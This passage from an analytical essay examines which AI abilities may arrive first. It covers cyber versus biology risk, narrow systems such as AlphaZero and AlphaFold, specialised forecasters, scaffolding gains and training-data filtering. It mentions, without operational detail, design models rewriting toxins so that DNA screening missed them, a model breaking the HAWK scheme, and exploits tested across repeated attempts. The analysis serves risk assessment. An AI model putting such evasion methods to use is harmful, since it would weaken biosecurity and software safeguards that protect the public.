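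HAWK's security depends on a *lattice*, a kind of mathematical grid. According to CyberScoop, HAWK's keys would have to double in size to make up for the attack, and Anthropic thinks this would remove much of the scheme's appeal. The US standards agency, NIST, was still reviewing HAWK when the weakness became known.

Anthropic's researchers chose to work on cryptography, but these findings are still a by-product in the sense that much of the skill they required is also what mathematicians want from an AI system. A developer would find it very hard to advance that skill while holding back codebreaking. The same skill also helps defenders, who can repair or reject a proposed scheme if they find its flaws before it is used.

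### Why cyber may differ from biology

The evidence that weapons-relevant abilities closely follow general capability is strongest for hazardous knowledge, where biology, chemistry and cybersecurity look similar. Practical ability probably follows general capability more closely in cybersecurity than in biology, because a model with the right tools can do all the cybersecurity work itself, and many of the skills involved are ordinary programming skills. In biology, a person still has to do the laboratory work, and a better model doesn't remove bottlenecks such as equipment and materials.

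Cyber ability may also be easier than biological ability to raise ahead of a model's other abilities. A computer can check whether an exploit works, so developers can use reinforcement learning to train a model on thousands of examples. A strong link between cyber ability and general capability is therefore compatible with large jumps like that of Mythos Preview. Biology experiments are slow and expensive to check, and developers can filter some biological knowledge out of the training data. Specialised biological design models are a separate concern, because their abilities need not follow those of general-purpose models.

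OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra at a higher risk level in cybersecurity than in biology, which fits this difference. But the two levels depend on where OpenAI set its thresholds as well as on what the model can do. The Cyber ECI also can't show which field is advancing faster, because Epoch AI scales it to rise at the same pace as the general index. For biology, the most useful evidence would be a repeat of the laboratory trial in which different groups used weaker and stronger models, with enough participants to detect a doubling of the completion rate.

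## Narrow systems that excel in one domain

A *narrow system* is an AI built or trained for one domain, with little ability outside it. DeepMind's AlphaZero plays chess far better than any person but cannot explain its moves in words. An AI forecaster or treaty inspector that narrow would make it easier to choose which abilities arrive first, because it would provide the helpful ability without anything a weapons builder could use. But narrow training works extremely well for some tasks and badly for others.

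### AlphaZero and self-play

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe how AlphaZero learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) from the rules alone. It combines a neural network with a *tree search*, which looks ahead through possible continuations. Training repeats five steps:

1. The network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move, p, and an estimate of the final result, v, between −1 and 1.
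2. The search explores many continuations. It favours moves that the network rates highly, that lead to good positions and that it has tried less often. The share of visits each move receives gives a new set of probabilities, π.
3. The program chooses moves for both sides in this way until the game ends. The rules then give the result, z, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.
4. Training adjusts the network to bring v closer to z and p closer to π.
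5. The updated network plays the next games.

The quantity that training minimises is

(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The last term keeps the network's weights, θ, from growing too large. The first term is 0.64 if the network estimates v = 0.2 in a game it goes on to win, and 0.04 if it estimates v = 0.8. If there are two legal moves and the search gives one of them 80% of its visits, the second term is 0.69 when the network rates the moves equally and 0.50 when it matches the search.

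AlphaZero's search usually plays better than its neural network alone, so the network improves by learning to imitate the search, and a stronger network improves the next search. This process needs no human games. AlphaZero trained on nearly 2.9 billion positions, including some repeats, and overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours, although it used thousands of specialised chips. It then won 28 games against Stockfish, drew 72 and lost none, while examining 80,000 positions a second compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

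*Learning to Play* (2026) credits AlphaZero as the first program to show that a game-playing system can be both general and strong. Its method is general, but Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy for each game, so the copy that mastered chess could not play Go.

### AlphaFold and protein structures

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and finding that shape in a laboratory can take months or years. Folding has no fast, exact simulator that a program could use the way a chess program uses the rules of chess. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, relied instead on the measured structures of about 100,000 different proteins, which laboratories had already placed in a public archive.

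Given a new protein, AlphaFold first searches databases for related sequences. If two positions in the chain tend to change together across related proteins, they are probably close to each other in the folded shape. One part of the network uses such clues to work out which amino acids are neighbours, and another part places each of them in space. The network then refines the result by processing it several more times. During training, the program compares the predicted positions of atoms with the measured ones and adjusts the network to reduce the error.

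To get more training data, Jumper and colleagues then used a trained network to predict structures for about 350,000 other sequences. They kept the high-confidence predictions and trained a new network on a mixture of predicted and measured structures, with predictions making up three-quarters of the examples.

AlphaFold competed in a biennial contest to predict protein structures that nobody had yet published. Its median error for the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. But its accuracy fell substantially for proteins with fewer than about 30 known relatives. *Starting at Go* (Rothman, 2023) points out that the achievement rested on decades of experimental work. A developer who wanted an equivalent for another field would need similar work to have been done there.

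### Conditions for narrow superiority

The chess and protein systems both had plenty to learn from, either a simulator or a large archive. A computer could score their attempts, so nobody had to judge each one. The task also stayed the same, since neither the rules of chess nor the physics of proteins changes as a system improves. Under these conditions, practice can replace the broad knowledge that a person would bring to a new problem.

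Coordination abilities meet the conditions only partly:

| Task | Data or simulator | Score | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Many past events, few good questions | Clear but noisy | The world changes |
| Negotiation | Artificial games, no simulator of real parties | Clear in games, disputed in treaties | Opponents adapt |
| Treaty verification | Few confirmed violations | True answer often unknown | Cheats adapt |
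| Biological design | Billions of natural sequences | Structure is easy to score, function needs experiments | Physics stays the same |
| Exploiting software flaws | Software runs in a test environment | A computer can check success | Defenders repair flaws |

Treaty verification is the worst fit for a narrow system. Suppose a developer has only ten confirmed violations to test a detector on. A detector that catches only 70% of violations would still catch at least nine of them about 15% of the time, so even the test would be unreliable, and training needs far more examples than testing. Some parts of the job are more suitable. A narrow system can learn to tell underground explosions from earthquakes, for example, because seismologists have decades of recordings to train it on, but deciding whether a government is hiding something is a different kind of task.

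Exploiting software flaws suits narrow systems better than any of the coordination abilities do, which is discouraging for efforts to choose which abilities arrive first. Biological design falls somewhere in between because computers can't yet measure what a design does in a living thing, which is what matters most about it.

### Cicero and Bayesian bargaining agents

Two well-known specialist systems negotiate in games. Meta's Cicero, announced in 2022, played Diplomacy, in which seven players negotiate in private and then move at the same time. A planner predicted what each player would do, based on the board and the conversation, and looked for a good move in response. A separate language model, trained on messages from about 40,000 human games, wrote messages consistent with the planned moves. Filters removed messages that were nonsensical or would hurt Cicero's position.

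Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league, scored more than twice the human average, and finished in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. Self-play alone would not have been enough, because a program that practises only with copies of itself can settle on conventions that people don't share. Cicero's planner therefore penalised moves that human players would be unlikely to make. A treaty negotiator would be much harder to train this way, because few diplomats would hand over transcripts of 40,000 private negotiations.

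*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared a specialist system with general models and people. In its game, three players trade coloured chips. A green chip is worth $0.50 to everyone, and each player has a secret value between $0.10 and $1.00 for every other colour. After 216 people had played, AI agents played from the same starting positions.

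The specialist was a *Bayesian agent*, a program that assigns probabilities to the other players' secret values and updates them after every response. Suppose a blue chip is worth $0.90 to the program and there is one possible seller. If the seller's value is equally likely to be anything from $0.10 to $1.00, the expected gain from offering a price q is proportional to (q − 0.10) × (0.90 − q), which is highest at $0.50. The seller would refuse that offer 56% of the time, so frequent rejection is part of a sensible strategy. A refusal shows that the seller's value is above $0.50, which makes $0.70 the best next offer.

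These are the average gains from trade as a share of the theoretical maximum:

| Players | Two colours | Three colours | Four colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian agents | 74% | 80% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 62% | 54% |
| People | 60% | 59% | 54% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42% | 42% | 37% |

The Bayesian agents' lead over people was large with three or four colours but not statistically significant with two. GPT-4o matched people overall but made much more generous offers. In three-colour trades, GPT-4o gained an average of $0.44 from each of its accepted offers, compared with $1.21 for people and $3.17 for Bayesian agents.

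The design favored the specialist considerably, because each group contained only one kind of player. Bayesian agents assume that others will accept any trade that benefits them, which is true of other Bayesian agents, but people often refuse offers they consider unfair. Qian and colleagues see no reason to expect the agents' strategy to work in real negotiations, especially where the parties will meet again and need to trust each other. The general models also date from 2024, and GPT-5 has since come close to the maximum joint surplus in job negotiations, so the specialist's lead may not have lasted even in games.

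### Small models trained to forecast

Developers usually build specialized forecasting systems from a general language model. They train it with reinforcement learning on questions about past events, rewarding it for accurate probabilities. Many published results are *backtests*, in which the model answers questions whose outcomes the testers already know. Backtests are quick, but information from after the forecast date can leak into the model or its search results. Live tests avoid this problem by using questions whose outcomes aren't yet known.

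*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that a model with 14 billion parameters matched the accuracy of o1, then a leading reasoning model, in a backtest. The forecasting company Mantic later trained gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on about 10,000 questions. According to Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, the model's score on Metaculus questions from the second quarter of 2025 rose from 38.6 to 45.8, marginally above the best general models. On this scale, always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. The gain is equivalent to raising the probability the model typically gave the true outcome from 65% to 69%.

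Some of that gain could come from leakage. Mantic's training questions ran from August 2024 to December 2025, so they overlapped with the test period, and later questions may have revealed the outcomes of earlier events. Mantic's good results in live tournaments up to the fall of 2025 came from general models without fine-tuning, so they don't confirm the backtest.

The live evidence comes mainly from Lightning Rod Labs, a company that sells custom forecasting models. For *Foresight 32B beats frontier LLMs on live Polymarket predictions*, the company collected forecasts on 251 open questions on 25 July 2025 and scored them a month later. Foresight-32B had a Brier score of 0.199, while Qwen3-32B, the general model it started from, scored 0.253, slightly worse than always answering 50%. The market did better than both, at 0.170. The company's model card, *Foresight-32B*, gives 0.205 for OpenAI's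 o3.

The improvement over Qwen3-32B is much too large to be luck, but the lead over o3 could be. If the two models' scores on a single question typically differed by 0.1, the standard error over 251 questions would be about 0.006, as large as the lead.

Much of Foresight-32B's improvement probably came from learning how confident to be. Its average calibration error, the gap between stated probabilities and how often the events happened, fell from 19.2% to 6.0%. If that error were the same at every level of confidence, better calibration would account for 0.192² − 0.060² = 0.033 of the 0.054 improvement in the Brier score, or about 60%. A developer can correct overconfidence without making a model better at anything else, so Foresight-32B is a plausible example of improving one skill alone.

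A later version, Foresight V3, has done well in live tests run by others. Lightning Rod Labs' *How we built the number 1 AI forecaster* reports that it came first on Prophet Arena, ahead of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Every model there gets the same information, so better searching can't explain the result. Lightning Rod Labs' *AI reaches human superforecaster range* reports that Foresight V3 ranked fourth on ForecastBench, with 67.7 points to the superforecasters' 69.3.

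Fine-tuning doesn't always help. *Scaffolding vs reinforcement finetuning for AI forecasting* describes a fine-tuned bot that did worse than simpler bots in a Metaculus tournament. It had learned to reason about research but not to find good research. However, it answered only 35 questions and had more complicated scaffolding than the other bots, so fine-tuning may not have been the cause.

### How much a specialist forecaster still needs general models

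Mantic's newest forecaster is the clearest example of good forecasting at a modest level of general capability. Thinking Machines' *Training a Scalable Forecasting Agent (Guest Post with Mantic)* (2026) reports that the forecaster is about as accurate as Claude Fable 5.2 at medium effort, at one-fifteenth of the cost per forecast. It started from Inkling 2 Small, which scores 31 on the Artificial Analysis index, according to Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026). That is less than half of Fable 5.2's score at maximum effort. The accuracy comparison comes from Mantic and covers 200 held-out questions. All the forecast dates fell between mid-September and late November 2026, so the comparison doesn't measure accuracy on forecasts more than ten weeks ahead.

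Mantic's account also shows how far forecasting is from the conditions AlphaZero trained under. Three major platforms resolved roughly 848,000 numerical questions in 2026, but only about 3,900 remained after Mantic removed duplicates, poor questions and topics such as sport. Mantic used language models to write 45,000 more from the news. Luck also makes scores noisy. In one simulation, an overconfident forecast beat a perfectly calibrated one 60% of the time, even though the calibrated forecast did better on average. To reduce this noise, Mantic also rewards its model for agreeing with forecasts from a group of frontier models.

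So general models supply the starting point, many of the questions and part of the reward. A forecaster made this way can be much cheaper than the best general models, but it would be hard to develop far ahead of them. It is also not narrow in the way AlphaZero is. Mantic's version of gpt-oss-120b started with everything that model knew about biology and programming, and training on forecasts probably did not erase that knowledge.

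### When a specialist's lead lasts

In language tasks, general models have often overtaken specialists. Google's Med-PaLM 2, which had extra training in medicine, scored 86.5% on medical exam questions in 2023. Later that year, Microsoft researchers got 90.2% from GPT-4 with better prompts and no extra medical training. GPT-4's training data probably included much of the same material, and OpenAI had spent far more on it than anyone would spend on a medical model.

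Forecasting has partly followed this pattern. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes the typical AI superforecaster as a frontier general model with scaffolding. If a specialist is 6 points ahead of the best general model and never improves, general models gaining 14 points a year will catch up in about five months. The specialist's developers can keep the lead only by collecting new data or starting again from a better model, as Mantic has done.

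A narrow system's lead lasts longer when the skill is largely absent from ordinary text or needs a special kind of calculation. Reading more articles about proteins won't teach a language model to place thousands of atoms to within an ångström, and AlphaZero's strength depends on examining tens of thousands of positions a second. Private data can also protect a lead. Leads in forecasting and negotiation are less secure than in protein folding because both consist largely of reading, reasoning and writing.

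General models can also use narrow systems as tools. A language model that can run AlphaFold doesn't need to predict protein structures itself. This makes both helpful and dangerous narrow systems available to more people.

### Biological design models and other dangerous specialists

*Biological design models* learn from genetic sequences or protein structures, much as language models learn from text, and propose new proteins or whole genomes. Data is plentiful; one database that Jumper and colleagues assembled for AlphaFold covers 2.2 billion protein sequences. AlphaFold's structure predictions also let designers quickly reject some bad designs, but a protein with the right shape may still not do its job, and testing whether it does requires an experiment.

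In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported that genome models had designed complete, working bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria and not people. Sixteen of roughly 300 designs worked. That is impressive for whole genomes, but the researchers started from a tiny, exceptionally well-studied virus, and experts had to build and test each design. The result doesn't show that a model could design a dangerous human virus, and the models' developers had left viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms out of the training data.

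The following month, Microsoft researchers reported that protein design models could rewrite known toxins in ways that some DNA suppliers' screening software missed. The software's makers then improved it, although it still missed a few of the rewritten toxins. The researchers didn't make any of them, so nobody knows how many would have been harmful. Design models had clearly weakened a safeguard, but the study is much weaker evidence that they had made an attack easier to complete.

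The ECI covers language models, so a new design model could bring a large advance in one area of biology without changing any general score. Novices would still face the laboratory problems that held back most participants in the 2026 trial, so design models probably matter more when experts use them.

Language models can become dangerous specialists too. gpt-oss-120b allows a rare comparison because different developers have tried to specialize it in dangerous domains and in forecasting. OpenAI's *gpt-oss* reports that the company fine-tuned the model as an attacker might and concluded that it could not reach the "High" risk level in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. Mantic, by contrast, brought the same model's forecasting up to the level of the best general models.

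This suggests that fine-tuning improves forecasting more easily than weapons-relevant ability, but Mantic wanted to match existing models, while OpenAI tested for a fixed level that the best models of the time had barely reached, if at all. An attacker starting from one of today's open-weight models would be much closer to that level. OpenAI also wanted to release gpt-oss-120b and had an interest in finding it safe.

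### Effect on the order of arrival

Specialist systems for both abilities make it harder to predict which arrives first. In the earlier example with uncertain thresholds, the helpful ability had a 19% chance of coming first without a boost. Suppose specialists might also shift either ability's arrival by an unpredictable amount, with a standard deviation of 6 points. The chance rises to 31% because the added uncertainty moves the odds closer to even. But a developer who wants a 90% chance that the helpful ability comes first now needs a boost of 18 points instead of 12.

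Narrow systems help control which abilities arrive first only if someone deliberately builds them for protective tasks and the dangerous task is harder to specialise in. The most promising pair is probably epidemic forecasting and pathogen design, because developers can check forecasts against public records but need laboratory work to test a design. Even so, existing forecasting systems are mostly good at short-term questions, and officials would want warnings much further ahead.

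## How scaffolding, retrieval and ensembling specialise a general model

A developer can also make a general model better at one task without training it further. *Scaffolding* is software around the model that can split a question into parts, look up the news, run the model several times and correct its answers. *Retrieval* finds documents and puts them into the model's prompt, and *ensembling* combines several answers into one. This is an attractive way to make forecasting ability arrive earlier, because the software is cheap and the model stays the same.

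### One question from start to finish

In mid-2026, Alexander asked a system from the company FutureSearch how likely the rate of colds in the United States was to halve by 2040. Within two minutes, it had started three *subagents*, which are copies of a model that work on separate parts of a problem, and had read 16 websites. After five minutes it answered 7%, citing 212 sources, and the forecast cost $8.

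The answer was low because three things all had to go right. Someone had to find a treatment that works against more than 200 viruses, get it approved and produced in time, and persuade people to use it for a mild illness. With invented chances of 30%, 50% and 50% for these steps, the overall chance would be 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 7.5%. Each probability has to assume that the earlier steps succeeded, or the product will be wrong.

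A rival system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. Their agreement is mildly reassuring, but nobody will know the answer for years.

Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, describe the remaining steps in more detail. They work at an AI lab belonging to the investment firm Bridgewater, and their system works like this:

1. Ten copies of a model research the question separately. Each one chooses its own searches and uses the results to decide what to look up next.
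2. Each copy writes down its reasoning and a probability.
3. A supervisor, which is also a language model, reads the ten explanations and looks for disagreements, such as different views of how often similar events happen. It runs more searches to settle them.
4. If the supervisor is highly confident in its own forecast, that forecast replaces the average of the ten. Otherwise the average stands.
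5. A formula moves the result further from 50%.

Alur and colleagues tested the steps on 498 ForecastBench questions from July 2024, mostly using OpenAI's o3. Lower scores are better:

| Version | Brier score |
|---|---|
| No search | 0.1230 |
| Best search with queries fixed in advance | 0.1174 |
| Adaptive search, one forecast | 0.1182 |
| Adaptive search, average of ten | 0.1140 |
| Adaptive search, supervisor | 0.1125 |
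| Adaptive search, average of ten, final correction | 0.1076 |
| Superforecasters | 0.1110 |

### Search

Adaptive search improved the score by 7% on the ForecastBench questions, but it made a far bigger difference on 64 prediction-market questions that closed in August 2025. On those, the system scored 0.100 with search, compared with 0.361 without it, a score much worse than always answering 50% would get. The market questions came more than a year later, so the model's own knowledge was more out of date. ForecastBench also has many questions that can be answered fairly well from past data, without any news.

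Karger and colleagues found in 2024 that search didn't help. Alur and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that the earlier systems searched badly. With the weaker of two search services and fixed queries, their own system scored 0.1217, hardly better than without search. The other is that the earlier models could see market prices, which already reflect the news. On the 76 questions from markets, giving the model the price closed about 42% of the gap between no search and adaptive search.

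Search can also leak the answers in a backtest. Alur and colleagues asked a search service for information from before 21 July 2024 and got a share price from July 2025, apparently because the page updated itself. They estimate that 1.65% of their search results leaked later information. When they removed every suspicious result, the score changed by less than 1%, so leakage probably doesn't explain their main findings. But on another set of questions, gpt-oss-120b looked like the best forecaster, and 17% of its searches returned leaked information, which affected 57% of the questions.

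### Averaging several forecasts

Suppose that each forecast has an error with variance σ², and that any two errors have a correlation of ρ. The sum of n errors has a variance of nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If the correlation ρ between forecast errors is 0.8, averaging five forecasts leaves 0.8 + 0.2/5 = 84% of the error variance of a single forecast. Averaging a thousand would still leave 80%, because the errors that all the forecasts share do not cancel. With a correlation of 0.5, five forecasts would leave only 60%. Adding a forecaster that makes different mistakes therefore helps more than running the same one many more times.

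Most of the improvement that Alur and colleagues got from averaging came from the first five forecasts. Their scores for one forecast and for the average of ten imply that the forecasts' errors had a correlation of about 0.95. The correlation is this high partly because every forecast scores badly when an unlikely event happens. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* reports a similar limit when combining different people's bots. Against the professionals, the best bot alone scored −4.5, and teams of two to ten scored around −2. Larger teams did worse because each added bot was weaker than the last.

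The evidence for more elaborate ways of combining forecasts is weaker. When Alur and colleagues had a model read the ten forecasts and write a final one without further searches, it scored 0.1168, worse than a plain average, because it gave outliers too much weight. The supervisor that could search scored 0.1125. That is 0.0015 better than the plain average, but two measurements of a single forecast in the same paper differ by slightly more than that (0.1182 and 0.1199). On a harder set of market questions, the full system scored 0.1258, slightly worse than the 0.1242 scored by a version without the supervisor, so the supervisor may not help at all.

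### Platt scaling

The last step is *Platt scaling*, which replaces a probability p with

p′ = σ(a × ln(p / (1 − p)) + b)

Here σ is the same S-shaped curve as in the ECI equation, not a standard deviation. If a is above 1, forecasts move away from 50%, and if it is below 1, they move towards it. The other number, b, shifts all the forecasts up or down. Developers usually fit both to past questions. Alur and colleagues instead set a to √3, a value from earlier theoretical work, and b to 0. A forecast of 70% then becomes 81%, and one of 50% stays the same.

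The correction helps because language models tend to give probabilities too close to 50%. According to Alur and colleagues, a model may give 60% to an event that deserves 85%. The correction improved their score from 0.1140 to 0.1076, a larger gain than averaging had produced. The complete system, including the supervisor, also scored 0.1076. The correction makes the error worse when the original forecast is on the wrong side of 50%. It can also improve people's forecasts, so comparing corrected machine forecasts with uncorrected human ones is a little unfair. However, Alur and colleagues' system stayed ahead even when they corrected the superforecasters' forecasts too, using the value of a that suited those forecasts best.

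The same formula turns 9% into 1.8%. If the event's true probability is 9%, the change worsens the expected Brier score by only 0.005, but it could matter a great deal to an official deciding whether to prepare for an epidemic. A developer who wants warnings of rare disasters should be wary of a correction chosen for its average score on ordinary questions.

Newer systems use a similar method. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) runs Gemini 3.1 Pro five times on each question, averages the logarithms of the odds and applies Platt scaling, with separate settings for each source of ForecastBench questions. For questions from one economic database, it replaces the language model with a statistical method based on similar past cases.

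### The nine-month estimate

In the fall 2025 tournament, the five best scaffolded bots beat simple bots that used the same models by 5 to 11 points per question. The best general models were improving by about 0.9 points a month, so Metaculus estimated that good scaffolding was worth around nine months of progress. The full range is roughly 6 to 12 months.

This probably overestimates what a developer should expect, because Metaculus picked the five bots after seeing the results. In the following tournament, the 95% intervals for the top ten bots were about 8.5 points wide, which means a standard error of about 2.2 points. If 40 equally good bots had errors of that size, the top five would beat the average by about 3.5 points through luck alone, which is equivalent to nearly four months of progress.

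Bots that failed are also largely missing from the evidence about what works. Metaculus's *FutureEval Forecasting Bot Maker Survey* had answers from 29 prize winners and only 10 other developers. Metaculus's best simple bot beat most of the other entries that season. Some of those entries used weaker models, but others may have had scaffolding that made their forecasts worse.

The nine-month estimate is too low because it covers only what the better bots added beyond the simple bots, which already had search and averaging.

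At 14 ECI points a year, nine months of progress equals 10.5 points. In the invented example, the helpful ability needed just over 5 extra points to arrive first, so even half of the estimated gain would be enough. The conversion is rough, because a month of progress in forecasting may not match a month of progress in general capability.

The next survey didn't confirm the earlier advice. Metaculus' *What AI Forecasting Strategy Works Best* compared up to 42 bots from the spring of 2026 on 33 features. Four features had p-values below 0.05, when chance alone would produce one or two, and none remained significant after a correction for the number of tests. Capping extreme forecasts, a strong marker of success among the fall winners, had no visible effect. Bots that averaged several forecasts did slightly worse than others, with a correlation of −0.19. That is much weaker evidence than the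 averaging experiment, which compared the same forecasts before and after averaging, because the bots in the survey differed in many other ways.

### Gains measured in computing power

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, measured improvements by their *compute-equivalent gain*, which can be used for any task. This is the factor by which training computation would have to increase to produce the same improvement. If a model with a new tool scores as well as a model without it that took five times as much computation to train, the gain is 5.

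Davidson and colleagues collected results for tools, prompts, scaffolding, ways of choosing among answers, and fine-tuning on better data. They measured each gain as the multiple of training compute that would have produced the same improvement. Most gains were above 5, and some were above 20. Asking a model to think step by step gave a gain of more than 9 on many benchmarks. Generating 100 solutions to a mathematics problem and having a trained checker choose one gave a gain of more than 26, but made each answer about 200 times as expensive. The extra training usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

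At the recent growth rate of training computation, a fivefold gain equalled about 10 months of growth and a twentyfold gain about 19 months. The true figures would be lower, because training methods were improving too. Davidson and colleagues took their numbers from the papers that introduced each technique, which tend to report tests where it works well. They also point out that these gains often apply to one domain, whereas more training computation tends to improve everything. Gains limited to one domain are an advantage for developers trying to choose which abilities arrive first.

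### Whether stronger models gain less

Davidson and colleagues didn't know how the gains from scaffolding would change as models grew. The gains should shrink if a stronger model already does what the scaffolding would make it do. *PieArena* found this in bargaining, where the frontier models gained least. In coding, whether the gains shrink depends on the task.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Model*, compared a minimal scaffold with more elaborate ones. On the real bugs in SWE-bench Verified, an elaborate scaffold raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score by 13.6 percentage points but Claude 4 Sonnet's by only 5.5. The stronger model had less room to improve, but this explains only part of the difference, because the scaffold also removed a smaller share of its failures (16%, compared with 29% for the weaker model).

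In the paper's own experiments on a similar test, the gain fell from 6 percentage points for an older Qwen model to 2.7 for a newer one. With 300 tasks, that means 18 extra bugs fixed versus 8, a difference that could easily be noise.

The pattern reversed on ProgramBench, where a model has to rebuild a whole program. Only the newest models consistently benefited from the elaborate scaffold, gaining 7 to 9 points. Weaker models couldn't use it well. Hu and colleagues also tested the scaffold's parts separately. Subagents with jobs specific to the task added 4.5 to 5.9 points, but subagents with general software jobs lowered the score. Compressing the record of earlier work also lowered it, probably because the model lost details it needed later.

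*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models with three scaffolds on research tasks that involve browsing and reading files. Claude Opus 4.7 had the largest gap between its best and worst scaffolds, 28 points on the harder tasks, although Starace had predicted that stronger models would be less sensitive to the choice of scaffold. That figure excludes runs spoiled by a software fault. If those runs count as failures, the gap falls to 14 points, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 has a larger gap of 20. The simplest scaffold also used a different web tool from the other two, which may explain some of the gap. GPT-5.5, another leading model, had a gap of only 6 points. The study is good evidence that the gains from a better scaffold don't reliably shrink as models get stronger, but weak evidence that they grow.

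Very large gaps between scaffolds are often due more to a bad scaffold than to a good one. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites tests in which GPT-5 fixed 46% of a set of bugs when using a scaffold made for coding and 12% when using a general-purpose one. Reasonable scaffolds can perform equally well. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found that Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 did no better with Anthropic's and OpenAI's own coding tools than with METR's simple scaffolds.

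### When the next model arrives

The gain from scaffolding disappears if developers train the next model to do the same thing without it. Reasoning models, for example, no longer need step-by-step prompting. But a developer who can move the scaffolding to each new model keeps the gain, which could hold a forecasting system several months ahead of general models.

Scaffolding has remained useful in forecasting so far, since Metaculus's simple bots kept falling in the rankings even as the models improved. Metaculus thinks newer models are better at using scaffolding, but the scaffolded bots' makers had also switched to frontier models.

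Scaffolding doesn't always work straight away with a new model. Alur and colleagues tried several models in their system, without the supervisor, on the harder market questions. GPT-5 scored 0.141, where lower is better. That was clearly worse than the older o3, which scored 0.124, and no better than a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. The statistical correction may also need adjusting for a new model. In the spring 2026 survey, bots that pushed their forecasts towards the extremes tended to do worse, with a correlation of −0.30. This result was just short of significance even before correcting for multiple tests, but it is what we would expect if newer models hedge less.

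### Effects on harmful abilities

Some parts of a forecasting system, such as Platt scaling or a supervisor that checks how often coups succeed, wouldn't help an attacker improve an exploit or grow a virus. Other parts, such as subagents, better tools and larger budgets, help with almost any long task. Davidson and colleagues warned about general improvements that also help with crime, and about narrow dangerous ones, such as connecting a model to robotic equipment that makes chemicals.

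The general parts of scaffolding help a great deal with cyberattacks. UK AISI and Irregular found that since November 2025, leading models have made good use of 10 to 50 times more text than cyber tests usually allow, and have solved tasks that no model had solved before. Earlier models mostly stopped improving when given a larger text allowance, so the stronger models gained more from it.

Repeated attempts may help attackers more than forecasters. Averaging five forecasts whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 removes only 16% of the error variance. An attacker whose model builds a working exploit 10% of the time has a 41% chance of getting at least one in five independent attempts, and can test each one by running it. A forecaster can't check which of five forecasts is right until the outcome is known. Real attempts are not fully independent, so the attacker's advantage is smaller than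 in this example, but the attacker can still test each result immediately.

A developer who wants to use scaffolding to change which abilities arrive first should therefore concentrate on the parts that only forecasting needs, such as good sources, records of similar past events and calibration. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found tentative signs that scaffolds made for one benchmark beat a general-purpose one, and Hu and colleagues found the same for subagents. But attackers can specialise too, and they don't need much money. Seven of the ten best bot makers in the spring tournament were hobbyists, and someone with similar skills could build scaffolding for a cyberattack. Davidson and colleagues suggest that developers leave a safety buffer by introducing protective measures before a model reaches a dangerous level, because others will improve it after its release.

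## Data and access that limit a skill whatever the model's general level

Scaffolding helps a model use information that it has or can find. A bargaining program can plan its offers perfectly and still not know how much the buyer is willing to pay. Four kinds of shortage can hold a skill back in this way:

- The training data may lack facts that are available elsewhere.
- The skill may depend on practical knowledge that nobody has written down.
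- The information may be private or classified.
- The work may require tools, a laboratory or an institution's cooperation.

In the threshold model, every ability keeps rising with general capability, so we need to add a ceiling:

ability = min(b × G + s, L)

Here L is the best anyone could do with the information and access available. If the threshold is 165 and L is 160, the ability won't arrive until L rises, even if general capability reaches 200. A more capable model may be able to raise L by working out what is missing, searching for it or running experiments.

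A model can work out a missing fact only if the information it can access contains evidence of that fact. Mythos Preview could find the hidden symmetry in HAWK without being told about it because the symmetry followed from HAWK's published design. But no amount of reasoning will reveal a randomly chosen password. Even very small amounts of evidence can be useful. Rathi and Radford point out in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) that GPT-2, an early language model, learned some basic French from phrases scattered through English web pages.

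### The Deep Ignorance experiment

*Data filtering* means removing chosen material from training data so that a model doesn't learn it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested it by training several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They tried to keep the models from learning the biology in WMDP, the multiple-choice test that stands in for hazardous knowledge. Their filter had two stages:

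1. A program searches each document for terms on a blocklist, which a language model compiled from about 24,000 papers on the subject. About 92% of documents contain too few of these terms to raise concern and go straight into the training data.
2. A small classifier reads the rest and judges whether each one really covers the unwanted subject. An ordinary article that mentions pathogens can therefore stay.

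The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document the blocklist flagged, about one in twelve. A milder version used the classifier in the last part of training and kept nearly half of the documents flagged there. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

Someone who always picks the longest answer gets 46% on WMDP's biology questions, which made the effect of filtering hard to measure. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also made a version in which the model rates each possible answer separately. On that version, the filtered models scored about the same as random guessing. Filtering had little or no effect on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

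O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered model only until it reached 50% on the full WMDP biology test, so the filter had a modest amount of knowledge to remove. The experiment is good evidence that filtering can keep facts out of a small model, but it can't show what a much stronger model would infer from the biology that remained.

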